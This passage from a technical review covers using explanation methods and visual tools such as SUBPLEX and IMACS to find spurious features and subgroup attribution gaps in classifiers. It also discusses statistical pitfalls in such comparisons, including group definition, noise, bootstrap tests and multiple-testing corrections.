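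They also used heatmaps to check whether the branches rely on different features. The attribution was on the water around the bird, the coloured patch or the person's face in the easy branches, and on the bird, the lesion or the hair in the hard branches. But they showed only five random images per branch. Even if a fifth of a branch's images did not fit the pattern, all five would fit it about a third of the time. Comparing the attribution inside and outside the object for every image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would be stronger evidence.

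It is unclear whether errors or explanations work better for finding these groups. Garg and colleagues compared their method with ExMap, which clusters heatmaps and uses the clusters to train a fairer classifier. ExMap was more accurate in the worst group on Waterbirds (92.5% against 88.0%) but less accurate on the celebrity photographs (84.4% against 86.1%). Ordinary training reached only 63.3% on Waterbirds and 40.3% on the photographs.

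### Changing the suspected feature

A cluster suggests which feature a classifier may rely on, but testing this requires changing the feature. Comparing images with and without it isn't enough, because they may differ in other ways. For example, the neural network's success at recognising horses seemed to depend on whether the picture contained a hurdle, but its heatmaps showed that it relied on the horse and rider. Horses jumping over hurdles have a distinctive pose, which could explain the difference in success. Removing only the hurdle from a picture would separate its effect from that of the pose.

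Anders and colleagues give a general measure of how sensitive a classifier is to a feature. It is the average change in the output f when one adds the feature to images that lack it:

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

X⁻ is the set of images without the feature, and h(x) is image x after adding it. The measure gives only the size of the change, so an analyst should also check whether the score for the suspected class rises. One can also remove the feature from images that have it, but this is often harder because the original pixels may be lost, as they are under an opaque watermark.

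Chormai and colleagues added the Chinese watermark to a quarter of their pictures of crates, envelopes, packets and safes, objects the network often confused with cartons. The network's accuracy on a test set of these pictures and pictures of cartons fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the unusually high contributions of the watermark's subspace from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points without retraining.

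An edit can also affect a prediction by covering part of the object or making the picture look unnatural. Adding a meaningless patch of the same size would help rule this out. Testing the same edit on a second classifier also helps. In the horse experiment, removing the tag hardly affected the neural network, so the edit had not made the horse harder to recognise.

Some features, such as a person's sex or a colour cast, are difficult to edit by hand. Delzer and Bender used a generative model to change each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. In one example, making the watermark more opaque changed the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", although the person's mouth stayed the same. Such edits can reveal a spurious feature without any clusters. Delzer and Bender then added these misleading pictures to the training data with the correct labels. For the smiling classifier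 in the earlier table, this raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 79.6%.

Someone still has to decide whether the altered picture should have a different label. In these experiments, a second classifier trained on unbiased data made that decision, but in practice a human expert would have to. For example, an expert would know that the number of cell layers is the correct criterion for telling growing follicles from primordial ones. A non-expert might rely on size, because growing follicles are usually larger.

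## What do interactive visual tools add?

Interactive visual tools speed up marking clusters by hand, which Delzer and Bender had to do. An analyst can view thousands of explanations at once, select some with the mouse and see which features stand out. It is less clear whether this helps people find real problems or only gives them more ideas about what might be wrong.

### A lender's three questions

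One such tool, SUBPLEX, came out of a year's work with a retail finance institution on its credit scoring system. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) lists three questions the institution's model developers wanted to answer.

The first was how the model's explanations compare across groups of customers. The developers wanted the model to use different features for customers with different demographics, instead of one simple rule for everyone, so they could see an attribution gap as a good sign. Popoola and Sheppard, by contrast, object to a lender judging men and women by different criteria.

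The second question was what the model learns without its dominant features, such as the number of mortgages a customer has. The developers hoped to find less obvious features that could be useful for new financial products. The third question was whether spurious information affects the predictions. One way to check is to add columns of random numbers to the data and see whether the model relies on them.

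### From attributions to a map

SUBPLEX runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a program in which data scientists write code and see the results on the same page. It works as follows:

1. Take each case's attributions, from LIME or a similar method, as a vector.
2. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions in which the explanations vary most.
3. Divide the cases into a chosen number of clusters with k-means, which assigns each case to the cluster with the nearest average.
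4. Draw each case as a dot on a flat map, with similar explanations close together.
5. Beside the map, show each feature's average attribution in each cluster as a bar, and the full distributions as overlapping histograms.

An analyst can revise the clusters by drawing a loop around some dots, seeing how their attributions differ from the rest, and making them a new group or merging them with another. The analyst can then study the selected cases further in the notebook.

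SUBPLEX can also sort features by how much their distributions differ between clusters. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. In the earlier example with attributions of +0.4 and −0.4 in one set and 0 in the other, the distance is 0.4, because every attribution in the first set must move that far.

### A test with up to 10,000 columns of noise

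Chan and colleagues tested the clustering on 10,000 simulated cases. As in the balanced simulation for GAM, a different feature predicted the class in each half of the data. A random forest classified 99.95% of the test cases correctly, and its LIME explanations formed two groups. The researchers then added 1,000 to 10,000 columns of random numbers between 0 and 0.5 to the attributions. K-means remained fast and accurate with PCA, but without it became much slower and far less accurate at recovering the two groups.

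A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the groups' average attributions differ by 0.4 for each of the two real features. This adds 0.32 to the squared distance between cases from different groups. But 10,000 random columns add about 417 to the squared distance between any two cases, and this amount typically varies by about 5 from pair to pair. That variation hides the added 0.32. PCA can still find the group difference because the cases vary more along the direction that separates the groups (a variance of 0.08) than in any single random column (0.02).

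This was an easy test in some ways. The random columns were independent, but irrelevant features in real data may be correlated. PCA could then keep the direction they share. K-means was also run with the correct number of clusters. Chan and colleagues added the noise to the attributions, not to the classifier's inputs, so the test shows that the clustering can cope with noise, but not that the explanations can.

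### Gaps that the map creates

By design, the map exaggerates the separation between clusters. SUBPLEX first picks some cases at random from each cluster as control points and arranges them by the similarity of their explanations, but shrinks the distances within each cluster by 30%. It then places each remaining case relative to these control points, giving 30% more weight to control points in that case's own cluster.

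This can make a gap appear where the data has none. Suppose the explanations of six customers are evenly spaced along a line, at positions 1 to 6. K-means with two clusters puts the first three customers in one and the last three in the other. If each cluster then shrinks by 30% around its centre, the positions become 1.3, 2.0, 2.7, 4.3, 5.0 and 5.7. The gap in the middle is now 1.6, more than twice the 0.7 between neighbours within a cluster. SUBPLEX's calculation is more complicated, but it has a similar effect on the map.

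Chan and colleagues compared SUBPLEX's map with two standard kinds, multidimensional scaling and t-SNE, on simulated data with three clusters. All three maps showed the clusters, and SUBPLEX's was the fastest to compute. But because the data contained clusters, the comparison doesn't show whether SUBPLEX's map would also show clusters in data that has none.

SUBPLEX lets analysts supply their own map, so they can check whether a gap remains on one that ignores the cluster labels. Some distortion is still unavoidable. For example, a flat page can't show four explanations as all equally far apart. The bars and histograms avoid this problem by showing the original attributions, but they can't confirm that the clusters are real, because k-means separates the clusters by differences in those attributions.

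### Three trials on credit data

Chan and colleagues trained a neural network on the records of 6,600 credit applicants, each with 37 features, to show how SUBPLEX could answer the lender's questions. One of the experts they worked with then explored explanations of the network's predictions.

In the first trial, the expert found a cluster with no large attributions and removed it as noise. The remaining applicants formed five groups, each with different important features, such as recent credit inquiries, the age of their accounts or a record of late payments. With SHAP values, however, small attributions can mean that an applicant's score is close to average rather than that the explanation has failed. Removing such applicants could hide a group with typical scores.

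In the second trial, the expert replaced the important features with random numbers and retrained the network. The network now relied on a clean payment record for about a third of applicants. No feature had a large attribution for the other two thirds, and the expert concluded that the network didn't make consistent decisions about them.

In the third, the expert added meaningless features. These features had relatively large attributions in clusters where no other feature stood out, which suggested that noise affects unusual applicants more easily. The expert considered generating more training data for such cases and warned colleagues about using the model for them. But random error in the explanations could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would be to change the meaningless features and see whether these applicants' scores change.

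### What five data scientists said

Chan and colleagues also interviewed five other data scientists with three months to five years of experience. Each spent an hour exploring SUBPLEX with the credit data and describing its uses and problems.

The participants constantly compared features between clusters. Some noticed surprisingly high attributions for features that the developers had scrambled. They suggested that the model might be overfitted, that information about the outcome might have leaked into its inputs, or that the explanations might be wrong. Participants also often selected outliers on the map and asked what was unusual about them.

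All five paid close attention to the map, but most were sceptical of it. They asked where the axes were and what a dot's position meant, and one said the space "seems quite abstract". Several wanted to export the numbers and check them. Their doubts were reasonable because the map exaggerates the clusters.

The interviews show that SUBPLEX prompts people to form hypotheses, but they don't show whether the hypotheses are right. Chan and colleagues did not measure how well participants performed any task, and they list the lack of quantitative studies as a limitation. They also did not compare SUBPLEX with simpler charts or try it on a model known to be sound, so participants might have raised the same concerns about any model.

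### Comparing models instead of groups

Similar displays can compare two models on the same kind of data. *IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for image classifiers that cuts each picture into 16 pieces and estimates Shapley values for the most influential ones. A third model groups the pieces by appearance, and charts show each group's attribution for each classifier. The charts are static, but Schoop and colleagues suggest making them interactive.

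The IMACS paper compares two classifiers trained on photographs of flowers. In the second classifier's training data, half of the sunflower photographs had a watermark. Each classifier was over 90% accurate on its own test data. When half of all test pictures had the watermark, the first was 95.1% accurate and the second only 79.6%. IMACS put the watermarks in one group, and their average attribution was close to zero for the first classifier. For the second, it was higher than that of any other group, including pieces of sunflowers.

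Grouping the pieces by appearance has an advantage over SUBPLEX's grouping by attribution, because a difference in attribution within a group isn't just a result of how the groups were formed. Schoop and colleagues also tested IMACS on an untrained classifier. Similar-looking pieces still grouped together, but their attributions were all close to zero, so such groups aren't evidence that a classifier has learned anything about the pieces in them.

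IMACS also helped to explain why a classifier trained on satellite images of European cities was 93.3% accurate on European images but 38.7% accurate on American ones. The charts showed that the classifier associated residential areas with greenery, while one trained on American images also used rooflines and streets. Schoop and colleagues suggest extending the method to compare two datasets with one model, which would allow comparisons between groups.

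### A map of six clinical models

In *A Visual Analytics System for Multi-model Comparison on Clinical Data Predictions*, Li, Fujiwara and colleagues (2020) compared six models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital, using data from 12,886 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The system's t-SNE map has one dot for each patient and model, and users can select dots to see histograms of their attributions.

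Five of the six models had similar AUCs, from 0.89 to 0.91, but most of the six formed distinct clusters on the map. Li and colleagues concluded that the models use different criteria. Some of the separation may come from the explanation methods, though, because they used SHAP for four models and a method that follows the trees' splits for the decision tree and random forest. Of the two clusters they examined most closely, one contained mostly dots from a model explained with SHAP, and the other contained mostly dots from the decision tree and random forest.

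The tool also plots each feature's attributions against its values. Li and colleagues call a model consistent for a feature if the feature's value largely determines its attribution, and argue that clinicians can rely more on such features. But interactions between features also make attributions vary at a given value. In the earlier example with the score 2xs, the attribution of x is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever x is. By their measure, the model would be completely inconsistent for x, even though x and s determine the score exactly.

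### Tables, rules and strategies

A table can avoid the distortion of a map. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) clusters cases and features at the same time to show which groups of features matter for which groups of cases, and it chooses the groups to lose as little information as possible. In one small example, case 3 relies equally on features 3 and 4, while case 4 relies only on feature 4. Merging the two cases and the two features makes it look as if a third of case 4's explanation comes from feature 3. This loss of information is a form of aggregation bias, which MELODY measures. However, MELODY requires non-negative numbers, and simply dropping the signs to meet that requirement would cause the same problem as in GAM.

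*StrategyAtlas* (Collaris and van Wijk, 2022) combines a map with descriptions of "strategy clusters", groups of cases that a model treats differently. It describes each cluster with heat maps, distribution plots and a decision tree, much as VINE does with rules. Data scientists at the Dutch insurer Achmea used it on a model for accepting insurance applications. According to *RATE-Analytics* (Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk, 2024), this helped them improve the model the company was using. That is stronger evidence of practical value than an interview, but it comes from the tool's developers and doesn't show whether simpler charts would have led to the same improvement.

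Some tools group the data without using explanations. *Divisi* (2025) describes a notebook tool that searches for subgroups and lets users rank and refine them. In a think-aloud study with 13 practitioners, the tool helped them uncover surprising patterns and encouraged more thorough exploration. More exploration also makes it more likely that users will find patterns that are due to chance. For images, *VibE* (2025) notes that finding meaningful subgroups without human labels is still difficult.

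### Do users find more real problems?

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment with a known flaw. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018), in *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, asked 100 people to compare two models that classified houses as high-priced or low-priced. One model was trained on biased data in which, for example, larger houses tended to be cheaper. Participants saw either a table of individual houses or histograms of many houses, with or without explanations. The histograms could show correctly and incorrectly classified houses separately.

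Krause and colleagues found that people who saw explanations combined in histograms detected the bias significantly more often than people who saw individual explanations in a table. Individual explanations may have made detection harder. But in one comparison, tables and histograms worked about equally well. The researchers had chosen a task in which people could find the bias in every condition, and they expect histograms to be more useful for larger datasets.

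The result is also statistically weak. Each condition had only 25 people, and the smallest of the four p-values Krause and colleagues report is 0.031. A standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. They describe the study as work in progress and leave open whether experts would perform differently.

People also may not act on a problem they find. The biased model was more accurate (88% vs. 82%), and a quarter of the participants who noticed the bias still trusted it more. One wrote that the data must be more trustworthy than their own common sense.

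Collaris and colleagues surveyed 22 machine learning professionals and visualisation experts to measure how accurately they read a plot of each feature's attributions against its values, similar to the one in the clinical tool. Participants answered more accurately, more confidently and faster with this plot than with earlier charts. This supports using such plots, but reading a chart correctly is only one step towards finding a fault in a model.

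Maps can also give people a false sense of understanding. In *Pairwise Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Models on Tabular Data*, Wetzel (2025) analysed survey responses from 94 online workers, who each saw two of six explanation methods. A map of SHAP values got the highest average rating for understanding, 4.0 out of 5. But people were less likely to correctly answer a question about how the map worked than a similar question about ordinary SHAP charts. They did better with the map on questions about the model itself, but each method had its own questions, so the map's may have been easier. Across all methods, people who rated their understanding higher did slightly worse on these questions.

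## How do the definition and size of a group distort the comparison?

An attribution gap between groups depends partly on how the analyst defines the groups and how many people are in each. Changing the definitions can hide a gap, create one or reverse its direction. If a group is small, chance alone can produce a large gap.

### Groups that are too broad

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and each category makes up half the population, it accepts half of all men, women, black people and white people, even though it accepts every black man and no black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and found that standard learning methods can produce similar patterns on real data. Average attributions can hide differences in the same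 way, as in the earlier example with sex and age.

Checking every possible group isn't a solution, because some group will always look badly treated. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified, so they consider only groups that a fairly simple rule about protected attributes can define.

For numeric attributes such as age, the comparison also depends on the chosen cut-offs. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that people under 30 may fare as well as people over 60 while those aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. Suppose a feature's average attribution is +0.30 for people aged 20 to 24 and −0.10 for those aged 25 to 39, and the second band has three times as many people. Merging the two bands gives an average of zero.

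Narrower bands would reveal the difference but contain fewer people. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) point out in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that dividing the Adult dataset by race and ten-year age band leaves many groups with only one person. Plotting the attributions against exact age avoids the cut-offs.

### Missing and disputed labels

Race is harder to record than age. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) criticises fairness research for treating race as a single variable with a few values, often without considering where the categories came from or whether they suit the question. The labels can also be wrong. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) cites evidence that medical records are less consistent for some racial categories than for others, and that observers often disagree about who is Hispanic or Indigenous American.

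Even a low error rate in group labels can distort the comparison when one group is small. Suppose a dataset has 950 majority and 50 minority members. The records wrongly list 2% of the majority (19 people) as minority and 10% of the minority (5 people) as majority. The recorded minority then has 64 members, about 30% of whom belong to the majority. If the errors are unrelated to the attributions, the measured gap between the groups is about 70% of the true one.

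If group labels are missing, an analyst can train a second classifier to guess them. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) finds that a more accurate guesser doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of bias. In an extreme case, the true bias is zero but the most accurate possible guesser gives an estimate of one. The guesser can also create differences between the groups. For example, if it infers sex from occupation, the people it labels as men and women will differ in occupation by construction, so a model that uses occupation will show too large a gap for that feature.

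### Merging groups

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments shown in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022). In this example of Simpson's paradox, men had the higher overall rate because men and women applied to different departments.

A gap in attributions between groups can reverse in the same way. Suppose a feature's average attribution is 0.50 for men and 0.60 for women in one hospital, and 0.10 and 0.20 in another. If 80% of the men but 20% of the women attend the first hospital, the overall averages are 0.42 for men and 0.28 for women. Women have the higher average in each hospital but the lower one overall. Both results are correct, but the overall gap helps explain the difference in average predictions, while the gaps within hospitals compare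 men and women in the same place.

An analyst can get a preferred answer by choosing how to define the groups. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) studied models that predict whether people have public health insurance. They varied whether to combine racial minorities into one group, whether to leave out certain groups, and whether to evaluate the model on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles. These choices give 28 ways to evaluate one model, and its fairness score could vary greatly among them. Simson and colleagues recommend computing the score for every reasonable combination of choices, which they call a multiverse analysis. The same approach would show whether an attribution gap depends on how the groups are defined.

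### Selecting cases by their outcome

Some studies compare explanations only for cases that the classifier got right. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) does this for a model that detects diabetic eye disease, because errors may have many causes that complicate the comparison. The share of diseased patients the model detected varied by 23% between demographic groups, but the consistency score of its explanations varied by only 0.03.

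Including only correctly classified cases can hide the difference an analyst is looking for. Suppose a classifier detects a disease from one visible sign, which contributes 1 point if present and 0 if absent. The sign appears in 90% of sick patients in one group and 50% in the other, so its average attribution among sick patients is 0.9 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Among the sick patients whom the classifier detects, the average is 1 in both groups, because the patients without the sign have been left out.

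Grouping cases by the model's predictions causes a related problem. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) clustered chest X-rays using the predictions and image features of a model that detects enlarged hearts. In one of the 15 clusters, the model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. The cluster's main characteristic was that the model had labelled its images as positive, and any group chosen this way will have few missed cases, many false alarms and SHAP values that add up to a high total.

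### Three sources of noise

Even with well-defined groups, a gap would change if the analyst repeated the work. The variation has three main sources.

| Source | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate attributions | Explain the same cases again with new random samples | More samples per explanation |
| Which people are in the data | Resample the group members | More people |
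| Training of the model | Train it again with a different random seed | Averaging over several models |

Many SHAP programs estimate attributions by random sampling. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, give the 95% margin of error for an attribution as 1.96σ/√T, where T is the number of estimates and σ is their standard deviation. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many estimates. If the aim is only to identify a case's top features, the program can stop once their intervals are sufficiently separate from those of the other features. Kariyappa and colleagues found that stopping early and choosing better which features to sample cut the work to about a fifth on credit data.

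The amount of noise depends on the method and the data. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the median correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports less stable rankings for one neural network, with 100 reference cases per run. A case's usual top feature came first in 96–97% of runs on two small datasets, but in only 70% on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. The attributions themselves changed little, so this noise is a bigger problem for rank-based summaries than for averages. Repeating the runs can also take a long time, since explaining 9,000 borrowers a single time took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

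All cases usually share one sample of reference cases, so an error in that sample affects all of them and doesn't average out over a large group. In a linear model, the error shifts every attribution for a feature by the same amount, so subtracting one group's signed mean from another's cancels it. In other models, it may not cancel.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Retraining can change which features a model uses without changing its accuracy. Suppose age and years of experience are almost perfectly correlated. One training run may produce a model that relies on age, and the next may produce one that relies on experience. An attribution gap of 0.2 for age in the first model could then become a gap of 0.2 for experience in the second.

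Researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found neural networks with nearly identical performance that relied on different subsets of features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that retraining generally changed explanations more than resampling the reference cases did on datasets with 392 and 988 people, but resampling had the larger effect on datasets with about 45,000 people.

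*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes a way to separate the model's effects from those of the explanation method. It trains ten language models with different random seeds and applies several explanation methods to each. A pattern that appears in all ten models but with only one method probably comes from the method. An analyst could use the same design to investigate an attribution gap.

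Whether variation from retraining matters depends on what the comparison is for. A bank that wants to know how its current model treats two groups needs to examine only that model. If it claims that the training data lead to unequal treatment, or plans to retrain every month, it should check whether the gap appears in several retrained models.

### The margin of error of a gap

For one fixed model, the standard error of a gap in signed means between two separate groups, A and B, is

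$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the feature's attributions in each group and n is the number of members. The 95% margin is about 1.96 times this.

Suppose the groups have 1,000 and 25 members, and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both. The standard error is √(0.00025 + 0.01) ≈ 0.10, so the margin is about 0.20. An observed gap of 0.15 would be compatible with no difference. If the smaller group had 400 members, the margin would be about 0.06 and the same gap would be clear evidence of a difference. Adding people to the larger group hardly reduces the margin. With a million members in that group and 25 in the other, it would still be about 0.20.

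Explaining predictions for the same people repeatedly doesn't make the group larger. If an analyst explains the predictions for 25 people 40 times each, treating the resulting 1,000 rows of attributions as separate people would make the group's standard error about six times too small. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* avoids this by treating all the rows for one case as a single unit.

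In very large datasets, even tiny gaps can be statistically significant. With 500,000 people in each group and the same standard deviation, the margin is about 0.002, so a gap of 0.003 would be significant but probably too small to matter.

### Noise that more people don't remove

Random errors in individual attributions cancel in the signed mean but not in the mean absolute value. Suppose a feature's true attribution is zero for everyone, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The expected mean absolute value is then

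$$E\lvert\hat\phi\rvert = s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s$$

Including more people makes this average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero. Noise raises the average most for unimportant features. If the true attribution is s, noise raises the average to about 1.17s, but if it is 3s, the average hardly changes.

This can create a gap between groups. If the standard deviation of the errors is 0.1 in one group and 0.3 in another, a feature that the model ignores in both groups will have mean absolute values of about 0.08 and 0.24. In a large sample, this difference would be statistically significant.

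The remedy is to make each attribution more accurate. Averaging 25 independent runs for each person before taking the absolute value cuts the false average to a fifth. For the mean square, two independent runs per person are enough. The analyst multiplies each person's two estimates, instead of squaring one, and averages the products. Because the errors in the two runs are unrelated, they cancel on average.

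### Bootstrap and permutation tests

The bootstrap estimates a margin of error without a formula, so it also works for medians and rank-based summaries. The analyst draws a new sample from each group, as large as the group itself, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recomputes the gap. The analyst repeats this perhaps 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

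Sampling each group separately keeps small groups from shrinking or disappearing in the sample. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) simulated six groups, one of which made up 5% of the data. With little data, bootstrapping gave slightly worse estimates than the ordinary calculation, because some resamples represented the small group poorly.

The bootstrap still can't represent people who are missing from the data. Suppose a feature has an attribution of 1 for 5% of a group and 0 for everyone else. A sample of 25 people has a 28% chance of including none of that 5%. If that happens, every resample averages zero and the interval has no width, although the true average is 0.05. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups.

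A permutation test, which Wang and colleagues used for GPF_FAE, can also check whether a gap in averages is larger than chance would produce. The test shuffles the group labels but leaves each person's attributions unchanged, so it doesn't require new explanations. Dividing each gap by its standard error makes the test more reliable when the groups differ in size and spread. PINT, described earlier, instead shuffles the outcomes and retrains the model.

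### Why measured disparities tend to be too large

Measures of how much groups differ are usually too high on average, because chance differences add to the real ones. Suppose there is no true gap between the groups of 1,000 and 25 people. The signed gap is then zero on average, but its absolute value averages about 0.8 times the standard error of 0.10, or 0.08. Feature importance disparity is also an absolute value, so it has the same upward bias.

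Lum and colleagues studied this problem for differences in accuracy and error rates among many groups. Write Y_k for the measured result in group k, μ_k for the true one and σ_k for the standard error. For K groups, the expected variance of the measured results is

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 groups, and each group is measured on 50 people. The standard error for each group is about 5.7 percentage points, so the best and worst groups will typically appear about 28 points apart. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance between groups corrects the estimate of how much accuracy varies.

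An ordinary bootstrap brings the error back because it nearly doubles the noise. The resampled results vary around the measured ones, which already vary around the true ones. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract about twice as much in each resample. They tested the method on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in total. The table shows how often each supposed 95% interval contained the true variance.

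| True accuracy | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every group | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same in every group | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

On the Adult dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The same correction applies to average attributions, with s²/n as each group's squared standard error.

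Reporting only the largest gap makes the problem worse. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses the largest difference between any two groups as its measure. It notes that the averages of small groups are noisier, and recommends bootstrap intervals and cautious interpretation.

### A thousand comparisons

Comparing 20 features in 50 groups takes 1,000 tests. If nothing differs and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about 50 gaps will appear significant. These false alarms may cluster, because an unusual sample of people can affect several related features.

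The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons, a gap must exceed about 4.1 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the group with 25 members, the gap must exceed 0.41 instead of 0.20. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real gaps.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged gaps. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag groups:

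1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m.
3. Flag the comparisons with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose ten comparisons have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03 and five values above 0.1. The thresholds rise in steps of 0.005, from 0.005 to 0.05. The fourth p-value is the last one below its threshold, so the procedure flags the first four gaps. Bonferroni would flag two, and uncorrected tests would flag five.

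The usual guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that a version with bootstrap p-values works in large samples if the groups don't overlap or the outcome is yes or no. An analyst can't assume that this result applies when comparing attributions between overlapping groups, such as women and older women, because attributions aren't yes-or-no outcomes.

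A permutation test can account for the overlap. After each shuffle, the analyst records the largest gap, in standard errors, across all features and groups. A gap in the unshuffled data must exceed the value that only 5% of the shuffles reach. If an algorithm searched for the groups, the analyst also has to repeat the search after every shuffle, because the search itself makes large gaps likely.

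Another option is to search one part of the data and test the results on another, as Chang and colleagues did for feature importance disparity. If the search produces ten candidates, the analyst runs only ten tests on the second part instead of 1,000. However, splitting the data in half makes each margin of error about 40% larger. The analyst must also fix the group boundaries before the test, especially for methods like CohEx, whose groups change between runs.

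Choosing which features to report raises the same issue. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fit a linear regression to the model's predictions. They report a confidence interval for each coefficient, but warn that the intervals don't account for the selection. If 20 independent features have no real gap between groups and each is tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one gap will appear significant. An ordinary confidence interval for the largest gap would therefore be misleading.

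### Borrowing information from other groups

Leaving out small groups avoids noisy results. *meval* (2025), a software package for evaluating models, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes define a group. But Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people.

Partial pooling keeps the small groups but moves their averages towards the overall average. In a simple version, the estimate for a group is

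$$w\,\bar\phi_G + (1-w)\,\bar\phi, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}$$

where φ̄_G is the group's average attribution, φ̄ is the overall average and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages. An analyst can estimate τ² with Lum and colleagues' corrected variance.

If τ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the weight w is 0.50 for a group of 25 people and 0.94 for a group of 400. An observed difference of 0.30 from the overall average then shrinks to 0.15 for the small group and 0.28 for the large one.

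*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) found that a model of this general kind gave more stable estimates of fairness than separate calculations when data were sparse. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy and Dudík, 2024) instead uses regression to share information between groups with attributes in common. For example, data on older men and younger women help estimate the result for older women. The regression estimates were considerably more accurate than separate ones, especially for small groups.

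Pooling can hide a small group that really is different. For the classifier that accepts only black men and white women, a regression that adds up the effects of race and sex would predict an acceptance rate of 50% for all four groups. Herlihy and Dudík test how well the regression fits the data, which can show that it needs a term for the combination of race and sex, but the test may miss this when there are very few people.

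Ferrara uses standard tests for large groups and Bayesian intervals for small ones. These intervals apply to rates of yes-or-no decisions, so attributions would need a different statistical model. For a very small group, the result may be a wide interval that includes both zero and a large gap. The data are then insufficient to tell whether the groups differ, and the result shouldn't be read as evidence that they are the same.

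### Explaining a model or explaining the data

The right margin of error also depends on whether the attributions describe a particular model or the real relationship between the features and the outcome. For a fixed model with exact SHAP values and a fixed reference population, a group's mean absolute SHAP value is an ordinary average, so the earlier formula applies, with s as the standard deviation of the absolute values. If the aim is to learn about the real relationship, errors in the model add uncertainty.

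Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define a feature's importance as its average contribution to the best accuracy that any model could achieve. This is a property of the population, so it doesn't vary between fitted models. Their confidence intervals account for error from both the limited number of cases and trying only some sets of features. When they predicted deaths in hospital, different learning algorithms gave similar importance estimates.

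Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, developed confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean square SHAP values. These SHAP values explain the true average outcome for people with given features, not a model's prediction. That average is unknown, so an analyst has to estimate it.

Averaging a trained model's SHAP values gives a valid interval only if the model's errors shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of cases n grows, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one based on the difference between actual and predicted outcomes. For the mean square, the errors in the SHAP values then only need to shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4). With 10,000 cases, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.1.

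The mean absolute value needs another step because the graph of |φ| has a sharp corner at zero, where the standard mathematics doesn't work. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with a smooth approximation:

$$\lvert\phi\rvert \tanh(\beta\lvert\phi\rvert)$$

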